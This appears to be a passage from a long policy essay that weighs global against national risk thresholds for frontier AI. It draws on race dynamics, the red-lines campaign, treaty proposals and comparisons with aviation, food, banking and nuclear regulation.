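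In newer models, a race is possible but not inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then waits for the research or its rival to catch up. Firms that are level pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, but race if they are well ahead of it. The paper also finds that both firms may simply race, even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

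*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a similar two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which a permanent race is possible when risk is low but not when it is high. Firms also find it harder to hold back when they can hide what their AI models can do. If real companies behave this way, a shared threshold would work best when governments adopt it early and can inspect unreleased models.

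Some researchers think countries would restrain themselves out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a country that drops its rules to get ahead gains no security, because the technology spreads and adversaries soon have the same dangerous capabilities. If these papers are right, governments would need little enforcement to hold one another to a threshold, but they would first have to be convinced.

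Among companies there is fairly good evidence of the pressure:

- Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason for dropping its commitment to pause.
- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
- DeepSeek's policy treats a model as less sensitive once another developer has released the weights of a stronger one.

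These choices are partly reasonable, but each company can use the others' choices to justify its own, and the standard can fall even if none of them wanted it to.

The evidence that governments are racing to the bottom is weaker. South Korea set a high compute threshold partly to spare domestic firms that were trying to catch up. But since mid-2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, South Korea's has taken effect, and China has announced plans for legislation. GCSP's article also lists a law in Brazil and a frontier risk framework in the United Arab Emirates. A race to the bottom would probably have produced fewer new rules.

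Strict rules sometimes spread beyond the place that adopted them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes one way this happens, the Brussels effect, in which a company follows an EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. DeepSeek's list of risks closely matches the four in the EU's Code of Practice, which may be a mild example. New York and Illinois borrowed California's definitions, though they copied a law that companies could accept. This spread has limits, since a company can keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did with one model.

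*AI regulation*, a study of competition between regulators, models rule-making as a game between governments and companies. A government passes a rule, companies comply or look for a way around it, and the government then accepts some evasion or extends its rule across borders. The game can end in no regulation, compliance, successful evasion or companies leaving. The problem gets worse when several governments compete, because a company can share its profits from evasion with a country that agrees to host it. ProMarket adds that companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they fear tougher rules later.

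At the moment, moving abroad doesn't do much to help a frontier developer avoid safety rules, because the EU's and Korea's rules apply to products offered in their markets wherever the company is based. Moving would help more in avoiding rules on training and internal use, which a regulator in another country has trouble enforcing. Countries could therefore compete to host training and internal use, the stages of development that outsiders see least.

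A common floor answers most of this argument, because it limits how far any country can lower its threshold. Countries would still face pressure to lower thresholds that are above the floor, so many might settle exactly on it, and a low floor could then do more harm than having none. A floor would not be enough for limits on how fast the leading companies may advance, such as OpenAI's proposed limits on general ability. These would have to be the same for all leading developers, because they are meant to slow companies down, and a company that accepted a stricter limit would fall behind.

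### Can one lax country undo everyone else's caution?

Suppose twenty countries ban the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and one country allows it. If a developer there publishes such a model's weights, people in the other twenty can download them, and a virus that somebody makes with the model can also reach people who never downloaded it. Every country's protection therefore depends on the laxest country, which is why people call this the weakest-link argument.

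If Anthropic's tests were right, switching off Fable 5 in June did very little to limit attackers, who could have used a Chinese model for the same task.

The argument assumes that a lax country has a developer able to build a dangerous model, but few countries have one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies in the world. It also reports that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

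For now, the question is mainly whether the United States and China both keep to a threshold. That could change as training gets cheaper. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms made huge computing facilities less important.

Not every harm works like a pandemic:

| Harm | Does it cross borders? | Can one lax country undo the others' caution? |
|---|---|---|
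| Engineered pandemic | Yes, through infection | Yes, because one successful attack may be enough |
| Cyberattack | Yes, over the internet | Partly, because each country can also improve its defences |
| Loss of control | Yes, if the model can act online or copy itself | Probably, though experts disagree most about this danger |
| Large-scale manipulation | Sometimes | Partly, depending on language and local media |
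| Discrimination or invasion of privacy by an AI service | Rarely | No, because the country where people use the service can regulate it |

The total damage from cyberattacks grows with the number of criminals who have good tools, so each additional country with lax rules adds to it. A country can reduce its own losses by fixing its software quickly, but a quick response offers little such protection against a new biological virus. Loss of control can begin before a model is on sale, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a global threshold for this danger would have to cover models that companies use only internally.

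In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) sorted nine policy areas by how much countries gain from cooperating on them. They considered harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to escape strict rules, differences in governments' capacity, and the need for national systems to work together. They found strong benefits for model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of computing providers and tracing the origin of content. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias and the distribution of chips.

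The French presidency's declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global". The risk of a pandemic is global, but a biased hiring tool in Lyon harms people in France, and French law can deal with it.

Against pandemics, a moderate minimum threshold that every country with a capable developer enforces would protect people better than a strict one that leaves out even one such country. A country gains little by going beyond that minimum, because its own models are not the main danger. Countries do not need identical rules, but they do need to close the gaps that cross-border development and use create, a point *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes about coordination in general.

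### The campaign for red lines

The best-known call for a global limit is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that bind every country and company, with a way to enforce them. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at the launch and an "uphill battle" ahead. The list has since passed 300 and includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who later proposed the perplexity limits. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has also signed.

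The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" that states can agree on, which makes them a minimum standard. They also make the race argument, since they want a treaty to stop companies from moving to less strict countries. National governments would write the prohibitions into their own laws, license advanced systems and punish violations, while an impartial international body would check compliance.

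Six subjects kept coming up in the campaign's workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Spillover and weakest-link arguments explain well why the first three might need a global threshold, but they apply poorly to children's safety, since a country can protect children from a harmful chatbot by regulating it at home. People may still want a worldwide ban to protect children, though their reason would be human rights.

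Most of the campaign's examples also lack a measurable threshold. One would prohibit deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", but a chemistry textbook does that to some extent, and the companies have not agreed on how much help is significant. The organisers reply that they do not endorse any particular threshold and that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions. That may have helped them attract signatures, but it is unclear whether the signatories would accept the same threshold.

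A year after the launch, the organisers and the group AI Safety Connect issued a narrower demand, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, until developers can do it safely. It objects that companies still set, measure and judge their own limits, and urges governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent bodies verify. The companies' thresholds for recursive self-improvement are easier to express as one number than their thresholds for other dangers.

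UN officials support the general idea. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November António Guterres, the secretary-general, asked the Security Council for "common baselines" for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A day earlier he had urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The campaign will therefore almost certainly miss its deadline of December 2026.

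### Proposals for a treaty or a global agency

Several proposals would give a threshold legal force. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, want a country to ask the UN General Assembly for a draft treaty that would create a new international agency, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September, about twenty leaders, including Finland's president, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A global threshold used to convene states would trigger a meeting, which is much easier to agree on than a ban.

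Researchers' treaty proposals are stricter than national laws. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested compute thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and only the highest matches the EU's. The lowest is less than the roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP that, by Belfield's figures, OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic. Bilge's proposal would require an international laboratory to develop any model above 10^23 FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25. That ban would cover all three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 in May.

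Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty with a single compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above the threshold, along with their developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty's drafters would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals their review covers, want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that it is dangerous, and suggests designing tests that would convince the public. Two countries with the same threshold could reach opposite decisions about the same model if they placed the burden of proof differently.

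The hardest problem is what to do about a country that stays out. Proposals offer three kinds of pressure:

- **Certification.** Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying whole jurisdictions.
- **Access to markets.** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, would make it conditional on a country's rules meeting global standards.
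- **Access to chips.** Belfield would have an international agency certify each country's regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced AI chips.

Other researchers doubt that a single central system is the best way to get countries to cooperate. Brookings argues that a network of overlapping institutions copes better when one of them fails. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) holds that different kinds of rules can do the same job, so national systems can work together without a single regulatory model. Both views are compatible with a global minimum threshold, as long as somebody checks that the different rules stop the same dangerous models.

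Denying chips would put real pressure on a small country that wanted to host a careless developer, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A shared minimum threshold without the United States would leave out several of the companies it most needs to cover.

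## Why might each country set its own threshold?

President Trump rejected global control of AI outright, but even a government that wants to cooperate may have good reasons to set its own threshold. Its computer systems may be easier to attack than other countries' systems, or its population may be much smaller. Its voters may want to take different risks. It may doubt that anyone knows the right threshold yet, or refuse to show other countries the intelligence its threshold is based on.

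Few governments have set their own thresholds so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined jurisdictions, from Kenya to the EU, that have no frontier developer but some influence over how people use the models. Only the EU and South Korea used a number to decide which models their rules cover, and only 22% of the provisions were binding. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted bills with mandatory duties for AI providers, but none had passed by the end of July.

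### The same model does more harm in a less protected country

Imagine two countries, Arvia and Belmora. Each point that a model scores on a shared hacking test lets criminals attempt 100 extra attacks a year on each country, and a successful attack costs $10 million in either place. Arvia's hospitals and companies update their software promptly, so only 1% of attempts succeed there, compared with 4% in Belmora.

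A model that scores 10 points leads to 1,000 extra attempts on each country. Multiplying the attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success gives an expected harm of $100 million a year in Arvia and $400 million a year in Belmora.

| | Arvia (1% succeed) | Belmora (4% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| Both set the capability threshold at 10 points | $100 million of harm a year | $400 million of harm a year |
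| Both set the harm standard at $200 million a year | Capability threshold of 20 points | Capability threshold of 5 points |

If both countries use the same capability threshold, people in Belmora face four times as much harm as people in the other country. To meet the same harm standard, Belmora needs a capability threshold four times as strict. The two countries can share a capability threshold and a harm standard only if Belmora's defences catch up.

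Countries differ in how vulnerable they are to cyberattacks. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) extend the term "trailing edge" to whole countries. It describes underfunded organisations with old computer systems that face better-equipped attackers but cannot make use of AI defences. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on government computers. The AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed got in through outdated software, default passwords and exposed services, which are probably more common where there is little money for maintenance. In poorer countries, internet-connected devices are also entering homes faster than institutions are learning to protect their users, according to *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026).

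A separate threshold for all developing countries would not solve this. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) agrees that some AI risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries, but notes that Africa's situation differs in many ways from that of other marginalised regions.

Belmora's strict threshold does not bind anyone in Arvia, which weakens the exposure argument. If Arvia allows a model that scores 20 points, criminals there can use it to attempt 2,000 attacks on Belmora, which would cost Belmora $800 million a year. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of liability for cross-border harm, similarly argues that well-governed states remain exposed to weak rules elsewhere.

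National thresholds work better against harm that starts at home. If Belmora's water company lets an AI agent run its pumps, the damage from a mistake depends on whether local staff notice and can take over. Belmora can ban such uses until its utilities are ready, and the ban works whatever Arvia does. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch study of disaster risk, similarly finds that utilitarian reasoning can justify different levels of preparedness in different regions.

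Belmora would do better to improve its defences against attacks from abroad, since halving their success rate halves the harm under any threshold. It also has a strong claim to a say in Arvia's threshold, which supports a common floor that takes account of the most exposed countries.

### Should a threshold be absolute or per head?

The American state laws treat 50 deaths or serious injuries as a catastrophe. Fifty deaths would be roughly one person in a million in South Korea, which has about 52 million people, and one in seven million in the United States, which has about 340 million. At the American per-head rate, the threshold would be about eight deaths in South Korea and more than 200 in India.

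Governments already use relative thresholds to decide who needs help after a disaster. eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* directs American officials to compare the cost with the state's population. Federal Register's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) lets them recommend that the federal government pay a larger share once costs reach $189 per resident, for disasters declared in 2026. That comes to about $7.4 billion in California and $110 million in Wyoming.

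A small country could suffer an economic disaster long before damage reached the $1 billion that American state laws count as a catastrophe. That amount would be roughly 15% of Montenegro's national income. Under the EU's Solidarity Fund, a disaster counts as major if direct damage exceeds 0.6% of national income or €3 billion in 2011 prices, whichever is lower. In 2024 the threshold was €35.4 million for Montenegro and about €3.9 billion for Türkiye, according to the European Commission's *EU Solidarity Fund* (2024).

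The argument is weaker for deaths than for money, because a death matters as much in a large country as in a small one. A purely per-head threshold would let Indian regulators disregard an accident that killed 200 people. The disaster funds avoid this problem because their only test is whether a place can afford its own repairs. It is also unclear which population to use when an incident kills people in several countries, or when a law counts victims anywhere, as California's does.

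A government could avoid most of this problem by copying the EU's "whichever is lower" rule. Suppose the threshold were the lower of 50 casualties and one casualty per million residents. South Korea and the United States would both stay at 50, and Norway's threshold would be about six. Large countries could not use their size to justify a higher threshold, while small ones would have a threshold closer to what their hospitals and emergency services can handle.

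The choice between national and global thresholds hardly matters for the very worst outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A disaster that killed a million people would probably cross borders, and any plausible national or global threshold would cover it.

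### How much risk is worth taking is a political choice

Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but that estimate alone cannot determine whether the benefits justify the risk. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) leaves that decision to the government. It also says that risk assessors should not decide alone which features of a risk to count, such as deaths, illness or the loss of species. For AI, someone has to decide whether to count manipulation and discrimination.

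Countries can reasonably set different thresholds. A country with few doctors might accept more risk from a model that gives good medical advice than a country where everyone can see a doctor within a day. Ideology and culture also affect how people see the risks, as *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) points out.

If governments don't make this choice, companies will. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 3% on how well it defined the risk the company would tolerate, and called its criteria "vague and discretionary". In the paper on open problems described in section 1, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues list how to set such criteria as an unsolved question and include affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

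Under the principle of subsidiarity, a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot do the job. This supports global action on problems too big for one country, such as engineered pandemics. But the principle also values self-government for its own sake, so a community may legitimately prefer to make its own decisions even if a higher authority would make better ones. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) sets out both ideas while discussing whether people should accept the authority of far more capable AI. It also warns that lower bodies may hand over one subject after another, each time by a proper vote, until they have little left to decide. A global body that began with tests for bioweapons could expand in the same way.

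However, voters can accept a risk only for themselves. IChemE's *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, written for the chemical industry, notes that one group may get the benefits of a hazard while another suffers the harm. If an AI model helped cause a pandemic, most deaths would be outside the country that approved it, among people who had no vote. The legitimacy argument therefore supports a country's right to be as strict as it likes, or lax about harm that stays within its borders, but not to be lax about dangers to everyone else.

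Defenders of national thresholds reply that global rules are often no more democratic. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Five were Latin American, they report, the rest were high-income countries, and none was African. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that institutions in rich countries define AI safety around the most advanced models, while people in poorer countries face automated over-policing, biometric exclusion and the suppression of dissent with imported AI. In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness.

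*The LLM Mirage* also objects that compute thresholds keep local developers out. This objection is more convincing against chip export limits than against the thresholds in the EU and Korean laws, since few developers in poorer countries train models anywhere near 10^25 FLOP. The complaint about representation is stronger, but it is mainly a reason to include more countries in the negotiations, and it does not make it fairer for one country to endanger the others.

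Countries that decide separately may also end up with similar limits. Danish EPA (2009) reviewed limits for industrial accidents in several European countries and found that they had converged. Under these limits, a member of the public should face less than a one in a million chance per year of dying in an accident at a hazardous site. The yearly chance of an accident that kills one person should be below one in a thousand, and this limit becomes a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. But these are neighbouring countries with similar incomes, and engineers understand chemical plants much better than anyone understands frontier AI.

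### Can different rules show what works?

Nobody knows the right threshold yet, and a wrong one would be harder to correct if every country had adopted it. A treaty written in 2024 would very likely have based its threshold on training compute. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as an alternative only in November 2026, and changing the treaty would probably have required a new agreement among its members. Even for national rules, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) advised Britain to leave thresholds to regulators and expert bodies, because a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

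American states show how such learning might work. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and acting too late may leave people unprotected. They see California's law as a way out, because it makes companies disclose evidence about risks and gives officials ways to check it. They expect the results to be useful to the federal government.

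The states may not learn much from one another, though. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same elements in all three frontier laws. Starting in January, their deadlines for incident reports will differ, so officials could compare how useful the faster reports are. But a developer that must meet the shortest deadline will probably send the same report to all three.

The same thing could happen between countries, since companies train one model for the whole world. Schwab and colleagues relay two views. In one, a company changes only the documents for each market, so the model stays the same. In the other, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice change the model itself, and the Brussels effect makes the Code the worldwide standard for companies that sign it. In both cases, countries with different thresholds would mostly observe the same model and learn little about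 which threshold was safer.

Experiments also have drawbacks. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal law instead. In the EU, national authorities run "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI products under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will exploit differences between countries' sandboxes, and that some sandboxes will attract far more interest than others. That would also distort the evidence, because a successful sandbox might just have attracted the most careful companies. For bioweapons, trial and error is too dangerous a way to find the right threshold.

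Countries could safely experiment with procedures, such as audits, reporting deadlines and test methods, even if they share a minimum threshold for the worst dangers. They may also have no good uniform rule to adopt. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, American states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

Countries can learn from one another only if somebody compares the results. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) recommended structured monitoring to find out whether separate efforts were organising themselves or falling short. Data from Schwab and colleagues suggest there is little to compare yet. Of the 136 provisions they found on testing and verification, only two called for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Most of those that required safety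 tests did not define a passing result.

### Secrets, and rivals as judges

Much of the knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with weapons is secret, and governments are reluctant to share it. They would be even less willing to let a rival judge their models. If Chinese and American officials sat on the same panel, each side would learn what the other's best models could do, and each could vote to hold back a competitor's model for reasons unrelated to safety. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study concluding that rivalry between governments rules out binding commitments, and that global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

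Allies can have trouble trusting one another too. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it kept the ability to switch the service off in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse with frontier AI, because the models belong to private firms that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

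However, governments can measure a good deal about a model's dangers without revealing secrets. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of its hacking ability that revealed nothing about either country's intelligence. Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

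That was an easy case because the testers were close allies and the model came from a rival. They also published scores and did not have to decide together whether anyone could release the model. Tests for nuclear or biological weapons would be harder to publish. Secrecy is a good reason for each country to control some test materials, and perhaps the final decision. It is a weaker reason to keep the threshold itself secret, since a government can usually describe roughly how much help from a model is too much without explaining how it would detect it.

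### When "national security" covers something else

A government can misuse the power to set its own security threshold. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, politicians have stretched the related term "sovereignty" to mean anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. Security claims can be as vague, and outsiders often cannot check them.

One worry is that governments will use these claims to protect their own industries. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that the Korean law uses revenue and user numbers to trigger stricter oversight of foreign firms. This is weak evidence of protectionism, because the rule only requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, and Korean companies already have an office that officials can contact. A rule that blocked a foreign model but allowed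 an equally capable domestic one would be much more suspicious.

Companies also make security arguments, usually for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a paper on countries that drop their rules to get ahead, quotes OpenAI's warning that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress.

The other worry is that governments could use safety thresholds for censorship. China's definition of national security includes protecting the Communist Party's rule, so a Chinese threshold for dangerous content can help silence critics. The risk also exists in democracies. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official who can block a model because it is dangerous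 could also threaten to block one whose answers embarrass the government.

Defence exemptions also let governments escape the rules they apply to others. Schwab and colleagues found such exemptions in many of the jurisdictions they studied, and the Council of Europe's treaty has one too. Korea's government sets the scope of its exemption by decree, so it can change the law's reach without parliament's approval.

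No test reliably reveals a government's motives, but some signs help. An honest security rule should treat domestic and foreign models of the same ability alike. The government should be willing to show its evidence to a judge or an ally in confidence, and the restriction should end when the danger does. The June order against Anthropic's models does poorly on equal treatment, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. A common floor would not stop a government from inventing a security threat to justify a restriction, because a floor only prevents rules that are too lax.

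## How do aviation, food, banking and nuclear rules divide global from national standards?

A shared minimum standard leaves governments free to be too strict, but trade rules on food let countries challenge another country's safety rule if it has no scientific basis. The rules for aviation, banking and nuclear power divide decisions between global bodies and national governments in other ways. All four arrangements have run for decades, and people who want international rules for frontier AI often propose one of them as a model.

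### Aviation: a common minimum and a duty to report differences

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Its council of 36 member states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on matters from pilot licences to airworthiness.

Under mutual recognition, each country must accept the airworthiness certificates and licences that other countries issue, provided the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A country can set a rule stricter or looser than an ICAO standard, but it must notify ICAO at once, and ICAO tells the other members. ICAO also asks countries to classify each difference, for instance as stricter than the standard. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list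 the shortcomings, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters.

ICAO audits national regulators, not airlines. Their average score for safety oversight was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, and they did worst at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. A country can score near that average without having significant safety issues, as the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported with its score of 70.05%. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities in 2025, and at that pace reaching every member would take almost ten years.

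Other countries impose the penalties that airlines fear. The EU bans unsafe airlines from its airspace, and it can ban all of a country's airlines if that country's regulator cannot do its job, as the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* explains. In June 2026 the list banned 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off the list that month, after 20 years of improvements in the country's oversight.

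The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise judges foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. After it downgraded Malaysia in 2019, Malaysian airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones, according to the FAA. The EU and the United States therefore enforce a global minimum by controlling access to their own markets.

Recognition depends on trust in the regulator that did the original checks. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and it grounded the aircraft later than China and the EU. European regulators then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

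### Food: stricter rules need a scientific reason

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, sets international food standards, such as limits on drug residues in meat. Codex cannot enforce them, but the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* gives them weight in trade disputes by presuming that national rules that conform to them are lawful. A country may set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification and has assessed the risk. When the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally, but it must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

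The beef hormones dispute tested these rules. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones and extended the ban to imports in 1989. In 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, to approve standards under which the meat counted as safe. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO the next year.

In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against Europe's ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle. They accepted that Europe could choose a higher level of protection than the Codex standards provide, and could even aim for no added risk. But Europe's evidence mostly concerned the general dangers of hormones, and the judges found that it did not assess the risk from residues in the meat.

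Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef anyway, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada to do so on a much smaller amount. Europe commissioned more studies and reissued the ban in 2003. In 2009 it agreed to import more hormone-free beef in exchange for the United States easing its tariffs. The ban remains in force, as the WTO could make the stricter rule costly for Europe but could not force Europe to drop it.

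The agreement protects exporters from overly strict rules but does little about lax ones. An exporter has no reason to sue a country whose food rules are too weak, since weak rules do not keep its products out. *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement*, a legal study, sees much of the rule of law in these provisions but warns against leaving too much to judges, particularly when their decisions rely on science.

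### Banking: a shared ratio that countries calculate differently

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets minimum levels of capital, the money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Its basic ratio is:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, plus extra buffers. Safe assets count for less than risky ones in that total. A bank with €100 million in business loans that count in full needs at least €8 million of capital for them.

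The committee's standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own laws. Some countries set higher requirements, as Sweden did for its largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Others keep the 8% and change the calculation. In 2014 the EU began multiplying the weight of many loans to small firms by about 0.76, which cuts the €8 million in the example to €6.1 million. That year the committee's reviewers rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", mainly because of how they treated some loans and derivatives, but the EU faced no formal penalty.

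Banks can also measure the same risk differently. When the Basel Committee gave 32 international banks the same hypothetical loans in 2013, it found that differences in their internal models could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. How strictly a common minimum limits banks therefore depends on the rules for measuring risk.

### Nuclear power: strict inspection for weapons, national control of safety

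Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, and use seals and cameras between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a quantity that could be enough for a bomb. If the agency cannot rule out diversion, its board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. North Korea later left the treaty and built a bomb.

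The rules for plant safety are much looser. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each country is responsible for its own plants and submits reports for other members to review. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a programme led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, also points to a treaty that requires countries to notify others of an accident that could affect them.

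This division is better explained by governments' incentives than by how far the harm can spread. A country with an unsafe reactor endangers itself first, while a country that secretly makes a bomb may expect to gain from it. Governments accepted binding inspection where they had most reason to fear cheating. The size of the spillover does not explain the division, because the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across much of Europe. AI has some of both problems, since a careless release endangers the host country too, but a government in a race may think the advantage is worth the risk.

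### What each arrangement depends on

| Arrangement | Agreed measure | Who checks | Producers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Detailed technical standards, with accident counts to show whether they work | National regulators, which ICAO audits | Few makers of large airliners, hundreds of airlines | Loss of routes and access to airspace |
| Food | Residue limits and similar standards | Importing countries, often at the border | Millions | Refused shipments, or tariffs on a country with unjustified rules |
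| Banking | Capital ratio, though inputs vary | National supervisors, whose rules other members review | About 30 banks of global importance, thousands of others | A poor grade and the distrust of investors and foreign supervisors |
| Nuclear weapons | Kilograms of material | IAEA inspectors | Few countries that can enrich uranium | Referral to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions |
| Nuclear plant safety | No binding number | National regulators, with review by other countries | About 30 countries with power reactors | Criticism |

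Frontier AI has fewer producers than any of these fields. Belfield estimates that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, which would make inspection easier. The other conditions are harder to meet, because governments have no agreed measure of harm and few qualified inspectors. Loss of market access is also a weaker penalty for AI. An unsafe foreign aircraft endangers Europeans mostly if it flies to Europe or carries them elsewhere, so the EU can protect its citizens by banning it and warning travellers. Banning an unsafe model would put financial pressure on the developer, but it would not protect Europe from an attacker who uses the model in another country.

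### Could frontier AI have a common floor or notified differences?

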